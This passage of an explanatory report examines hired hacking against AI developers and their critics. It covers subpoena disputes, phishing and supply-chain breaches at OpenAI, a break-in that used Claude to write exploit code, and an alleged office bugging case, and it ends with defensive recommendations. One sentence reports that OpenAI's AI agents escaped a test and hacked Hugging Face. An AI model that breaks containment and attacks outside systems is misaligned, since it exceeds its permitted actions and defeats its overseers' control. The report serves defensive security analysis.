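Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said that serving subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He denied that OpenAI had opposed the California law SB 53 and said it had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI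 alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking about Musk's money, since a competitor's funding could affect how a court viewed a group that supported that competitor's case. The argument for requesting a list of journalists and former employees is weaker, if Johnston's description is accurate. Someone who receives a subpoena can object, ask a judge to narrow it and complain to the press, as these groups did. But even a lawful demand can take up a great deal of time and money for an organisation with three employees.

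Nobody has accused OpenAI of hacking these groups, but the dispute shows that a developer may want to know who pays its critics and who talks to them. Private investigators can find some of this in public records, just as NPR used tax filings to connect DCI with New Venture Fund. A subpoena can obtain more, but only during a suitable lawsuit and if the court allows discovery. The identities of confidential sources are the hardest to get lawfully, so they would be the easiest for a hacker to sell.

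### Protest, political money and data centres

Some opponents of AI developers confront them directly, which rarely requires secret information. Members of Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and faced prosecution. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office representing them walked on stage during a public talk and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify. Protesters who break the law openly and argue their case in court rely on publicity, and a covert intrusion would undermine that approach.

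A client who orders an intrusion to win a lawsuit could also put somebody in physical danger, because executives' email accounts contain travel plans, relatives' names and details of household security that could leak. An attacker who already knows an address doesn't need a hacker, and nothing public connects the attacks on Altman's home in April 2026 to a hired intrusion.

Political groups in the AI debate have much more money than the street protesters. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. In the climate case the campaigners were far poorer than the company they opposed,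 but both sides of the AI debate can pay for consultants and opposition research. AI developers also support opposing sides, so it is harder to predict who would target whom in any future intrusion.

Data centres also cause conflict at county level. In December 2025 DeSmog, the news site that carried John's report from London, reported on emails about Project Sail, a proposed $17 billion data centre. It said the emails showed that county officials had repeatedly met the project's lobbyists in private but refused such meetings to residents who opposed the project. A developer, landowner or power company could want to know the residents' plans, and the residents could want more of the officials' correspondence. Local campaigners usually organise through personal email accounts and group chats, and one hacked account could expose their legal strategy, as Bruno's email exposed the strategy of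 Exxon's critics.

Residents can lawfully get much of what they want, because public records laws in American states often cover officials' emails. The company has no similar right to see the residents' messages unless somebody sues. It therefore has a greater need for an illegal source than the residents do, but also more to lose from using one.

### What a campaigner's mailbox reveals about a developer

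An intrusion into its critics' accounts can harm a developer even if nobody attacks the developer's own accounts. Former staff may write to a campaign group about safety problems, working conditions or unreleased products. Developers' policy staff also negotiate with nonprofits over draft laws, and their messages may be more candid than their public statements. Campaigners who lobby attorneys general or legislators may hold copies of letters, draft complaints and notes of private meetings.

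A competitor, a short seller or a litigant might reach a developer's secrets through an activist group with no security staff. The risk grows with each group that receives the same document. The developer's own systems would not detect the theft, because it would happen elsewhere.

The former employee could suffer most. Someone who wanted to discredit a critic could use the messages to identify confidential sources, and others might then stop talking. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told NPR that nothing encourages self-censorship more powerfully than the feeling that hostile people could invade one's digital life.

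A developer can also come under suspicion for a theft it did not order. Prosecutors identified ExxonMobil as the beneficiary of the stolen climate documents without accusing it of a crime, and the company is still answering questions about them ten years later. If hackers stole emails from a critic of OpenAI or Anthropic, many people would suspect the developer, even if a supplier, an investor or an overeager consultant had hired the hackers. The developer would look more guilty if it quoted the leaked emails in a court filing or press statement.

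Developers can reduce this risk by controlling what their contractors do. A contract clause requiring a public affairs firm to obey the law gives little protection if nobody asks where the firm gets its information. A developer could require its consultants to name every investigator they hire and explain how they obtained any private document. It could also refuse to use leaked material about critics until its lawyers have checked the source. These steps would cost little, but executives might prefer not to know what they reveal.

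## Intrusions at AI developers so far, and what security plans cover

Since 2023, hackers have broken into OpenAI's systems or its employees' devices at least three times, and in October 2026 prosecutors charged one of its engineers over a recorder hidden in a conference room. No public evidence connects any of these incidents to a private client. In most cases nobody has publicly ruled one out either, because the companies and officials involved have mainly discussed whether a foreign government was responsible.

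### Break-ins and phishing, 2023 to mid-2026

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where staff discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report that relies on two anonymous sources. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state. OpenAI later said that it had informed its board and fixed the flaw, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024).

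The hacker could have had a client even if the executives were right, since a freelancer selling to a rival company would also be a private individual with no ties to a government. Nothing public suggests that this hacker had one. Technical discussions would have been more useful to a rival than to a litigant, and neither the New York Times nor Elon Musk had yet sued. But OpenAI did not tell the FBI, and so gave up the help of investigators who could have compelled banks and email providers to hand over records. Prosecutors, rather than a victim, established that Wirecard was one of Aviram Azari's clients.

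In May 2024 OpenAI received a tip that a group called SweetSpecter was phishing its employees. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users seeking help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while a hidden program gave the hackers control of the computer. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), they wrote to both corporate and personal accounts. OpenAI contacted the staff concerned and found that its filters had stopped the messages before they reached corporate mail. It did not say what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not protect.

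A private client is very unlikely to have hired the intruders in that case. OpenAI described SweetSpecter as a suspected China-based adversary that was also phishing governments and had previously pursued political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. A litigant would have had no use for most of those targets.

The best-known allegation from 2025 concerns an insider, the former xAI engineer Xuechen Li. In 2026 there were two intrusions by outsiders within three months. On 11 May a hacking group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into 42 packages of TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications. The code infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the hackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories, according to SecurityWeek. The group also tampered with many other packages that day, so it seems to have attacked whoever used them. A client who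 wanted OpenAI's secrets would have had little reason to pay for such an indiscriminate attack, but thieves can resell credentials, and a hired hacker might later buy them.

Only the July 2026 break-in by the security company Hacktron has been explained publicly in enough detail to rule out a client. Its researchers found a flaw in Discourse, an outside service that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. On 23 July they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit the flaw, and it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had succeeded, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

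The attack gave the researchers forum users' sign-in tokens, strings of characters that prove to a website that someone has already signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could use one employee's account to read files in Monorepo, a large store of OpenAI's software. People familiar with it said it held algorithmic secrets but probably not model weights. To prove they had got in, the researchers suggested a harmless change to one file and included their company's name in the change. They then stopped and reported the flaw. They wanted a reward and access to more powerful hacking models, and they published what they had done.

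OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of data about its private repositories and of code changes. CBS News reported that some employees had connected ChatGPT to other applications, including internal email. These connections would have mattered more to a litigant, because an intruder with the same tokens might have read correspondence through ChatGPT without sending a phishing message or accessing the mail server.

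The method would not be expensive to repeat. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron estimated that the work would have taken two to three months without AI, but the team finished in less than three days. The cybersecurity firm ThreatDown found people charging as little as $800 for illicit access to the kind of specialised AI account that Hacktron used, a twenty-fifth of BellTroX's top price for one mailbox. The buyer would still need someone skilled enough to use the account.

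OpenAI later moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work because of the Hacktron break-in and an incident earlier in July. In the earlier incident, OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, with no human client involved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues". Other intruders may have been able to exploit some of these weaknesses before the engineers found them.

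### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a model that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. People there often discussed unreleased products, research, business deals and dealings with government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

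Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before the recorder was installed, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company met outside partners. In late September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a recorder that would encrypt its files. The complaint does not charge her.

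The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but nearby cameras showed Alfozan close to the room for about four hours on 28 September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. That day he also left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found a second recording board in the bag, along with his wallet and identification.

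The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. The indictment of 27 October did not add charges of espionage or stealing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

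ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) noted that the original complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. Prosecutors have since written, in a court filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve "his own business prospects", help a foreign government, or both. They said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets on which his wife and baby left the United States the day after his arrest.

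Alfozan's lawyers deny any foreign involvement and say that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government". One of them, William Pernik, said that Alfozan's own flight to Saudi Arabia had been a planned trip and that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November.

OpenAI could not recover any files from the hidden recorder's memory card, so the recorder may never have captured a conversation. But prosecutors say they found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's own devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. He allegedly sorted files by date, named them by subject, made AI transcripts and uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone allegedly held pictures of a confidential document about a partnership.

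The government nevertheless told the court in November that it was "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept him in custody as a flight risk, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case involved "no spy story" for the time being, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material. This is consistent with the government's earlier statement, because an employee can hold confidential material without having stolen it. Alfozan's trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

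Prosecutors allege that an employee tried to overhear OpenAI's executives and recorded dozens of the company's meetings, but they have not alleged that a litigant, investor or rival developer paid him. The alleged conduct does not show that anyone commissioned him. Careful labelling and transcripts would suit a customer, but they would also suit someone keeping notes for his own future business, and someone hiring him for a job would not necessarily have needed recordings. Prosecutors have said their investigation is continuing and could lead to more charges.

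### How much the lack of a public case proves

The absence of a known hired intrusion at a frontier developer offers limited reassurance, because victims can take years to find out. Adam Neumann of WeWork learned of the attempts on his email after three years, Citizen Lab named the hackers who targeted Exxon's critics after four, and Daniel Feldman says he had confirmation after at least five. Typical delays may be even longer, since these are only the cases that became public.

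An intrusion can stay secret because the victim does not notice it, notices a phishing message without connecting it to an opponent, or understands what happened and keeps quiet. OpenAI knew about the 2023 forum breach by April of that year, but the public did not learn of it until July 2024, and only because two people spoke to reporters.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a hired intrusion took place at a developer three years ago, and that one in five such intrusions becomes public within three years. The probability of an intrusion that stayed secret is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the probability of no intrusion is 0.5. If no intrusion has become public after three years, the chance that one took place is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent, only six percentage points below the original estimate.

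The result depends on both assumptions, and no one has measured either. The table gives the chance that an intrusion has taken place, given three years without news of one.

| Share of intrusions that become public within three years | Starting estimate 10% | Starting estimate 50% | Starting estimate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 8% | 44% | 76% |
| One in two | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| Nine in ten | 1% | 9% | 29% |

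A lack of reported intrusions would be strong evidence against them only if nearly all intrusions came to light. In most of the table, the starting estimate matters more than the lack of reports. For a particular developer, that estimate should depend on how many opponents have a motive, how much they could gain and how much they would lose if caught.

A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many intrusions than against a few. If five had happened and each had an independent one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would stay secret would be about 33 per cent. Someone who thought five intrusions and none equally likely should lower the chance of five from 50 to about 25 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because one hack-for-hire firm can work for many clients and a single leak of its records can expose them all. Many intrusions could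 therefore stay secret together and then become public at once.

The largest such leak, the list of targets that Reuters obtained, does not help here because it ends in 2020, before the lawsuits, departures and share listings that now give people a reason to hack frontier developers. Most of those disputes are also so recent that a lack of reported intrusions is weak evidence that none happened. The Times sued OpenAI three years ago this month, Apple sued it in July 2026, and Anthropic's shares have traded for less than three weeks.

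Little is also publicly known about intrusions at companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI's incidents became public because the company published its own account of SweetSpecter and disclosed the TanStack theft, researchers wrote up the July break-in, and prosecutors unsealed the complaint against Alfozan. A developer with similar incidents would have a much shorter public record if its staff talked less or the hackers did not want credit.

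### What the security plans protect

Developers' published security plans focus on preventing theft of model weights. Many draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers by their skills, people and money. The lowest tier is amateurs who can spend up to about $1,000 on an operation. The third includes criminal gangs, industrial espionage organisations and insiders, working with about ten skilled people, several months and up to $1 million. The top two are operations by the most capable states.

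By that measure, hired hackers are not especially capable. Azari's clients paid about $1 million a year for all his projects together, which puts a single project in the third tier or below. A developer that can keep out attackers in RAND's third tier could probably stop a firm like BellTroX from stealing its weights. But the same firm could read a former director's private email without having to get past any of those defences.

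Some developers have named private spies as a threat. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety and security requirements for its models, listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop, along with hacktivists, criminal groups and most insiders. But the standard was meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the list shows its plans in 2025 and may not be a current commitment.

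The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie stronger security to more capable models, and Google DeepMind's refers to RAND's security levels. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff, but not how they protect their directors' correspondence.

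These frameworks have good reasons to put model weights ahead of email. Someone who stole the weights of a dangerous model could harm people unconnected to the developer, while stolen email mostly hurts the company and its correspondents. The frameworks also deal with severe risks to the public, so a company can protect its email well without mentioning it in one. OpenAI's filters stopped the SweetSpecter messages.

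Constantin, summarising a Financial Times article, reported that OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. It hired Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and Meta bars most staff from the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. These measures mainly address foreign spies and insiders. They could also stop a spy hired by a private client to work inside the building, but not a hacker reading a lawyer's mailbox from abroad.

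Anthropic came closer to mentioning private clients in the filing for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that competitors, as well as people backed by states, could put pressure on its staff. It also wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Both warnings concern employees, but opponents in disputes involving AI developers often want documents held by former employees or by people who never worked there.

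After the recorder was found, OpenAI said that its security programme covered threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". Hired hackers are cybercriminals, so that list includes them in principle. But a team preparing for criminals may expect signs that hired hackers seldom leave, such as a ransom note or locked files.

### Protecting the people who hold the messages

The developer has different powers over each group of people who may hold its private messages.

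| Holder | What an opponent might want | Who can require better protection |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | Settlement limits, board disputes, takeover plans | The developer, as a condition of the post |
| Former staff | Old messages, memos and photographs of documents | Usually nobody, though the developer can offer help |
| The developer's own lawyers | Privileged advice | The developer, by contract |
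| Opposing lawyers and their experts | Files handed over in discovery | The court |
| Investors and banks | Unpublished results and forecasts | The developer, before it shares the information |
| Campaigners | Sources' names, drafts and strategy | Nobody |

Phishing-resistant sign-in is probably the most useful single protection because most hired hackers begin with a copy of a login page. A hardware security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or computer, works only at the web address where its owner registered it, so on a copied page the victim has no password or code to give away. Codes sent by text message are weaker because the victim can type one into the false page and the hacker can immediately use it on the real one.

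Developers already require such methods for many work accounts, but hackers can target personal accounts and relatives instead. If a security key costs $50, giving two each to 100 executives, directors and family members would cost $10,000, half of BellTroX's top price for hacking a single mailbox. The company would not need to see anything in the accounts, which matters because OpenAI and Apple are already fighting over access to former employees' personal accounts.

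Security keys would not have stopped every intrusion at OpenAI. SweetSpecter relied on a malicious attachment, and Hacktron's researchers used stolen tokens to skip the sign-in page. OpenAI responded by cancelling the stolen tokens and limiting what tokens from the forum could do. It could also stop senior staff from connecting their email to a chatbot account unless they need to, because each connection gives an intruder another way into the mailbox.

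Reducing the number of copies also helps. In the earlier example of a board memo kept in eight accounts, an intruder had a 34 per cent chance of getting at least one copy. With copies in only three accounts, the chance falls to 14 per cent, or to about 7 per cent if security keys also halve the risk to each account. A developer can get some of this benefit by letting directors and investors read sensitive documents on a controlled website instead of emailing attachments.

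Developers need written security terms with their outside lawyers. A contract can require security keys, limit access to named people, set a date for deleting files and oblige the firm to report attempted as well as successful break-ins. Large developers spend enough on legal work to insist on these terms, though a small law firm may not have the staff to meet all of them. A developer cannot make such a contract with the claimants' lawyers when it is sued, but it can ask the judge to put similar terms in the protective order, which controls how each side handles the other's confidential documents. The terms should apply to both sides, because the claimants' privileged messages are just as attractive to a thief.

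The Alfozan case suggests some cheaper changes inside the office. OpenAI held some of its most sensitive meetings in the conference room but put a camera there only after finding the recorder. It could have installed one earlier and searched the room regularly. Companies could also limit what their internal AI assistants reveal about where leaders meet, or alert security staff to repeated questions about it. By the time of Gioino's article, OpenAI had not told Fortune whether Alfozan's questions had attracted any attention before staff found the recorder.

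A developer that finds a hacking campaign should tell the people the hackers targeted. OpenAI told its own employees in the SweetSpecter case, and a warning would be just as useful to directors, former staff and outside lawyers. Recipients should keep suspicious emails because investigators may need them later, as Citizen Lab did in the climate case.

AI developers can sometimes find such campaigns themselves, because hackers use their products. When OpenAI traced SweetSpecter's ChatGPT accounts, it found questions about how to word a fake job offer and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them. A hired hacker who asked a chatbot to write messages to a particular lawyer or campaigner could likewise reveal the target.

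If the target is suing or criticising the developer, the developer would have a reason to stay silent, since a warning could help an opponent and invite questions about how closely it reads users' conversations. It would still do better to warn the person, because silence could look like complicity if the hacking came to light later. A developer that does not give such warnings is also in a poor position to ask its opponents for them.
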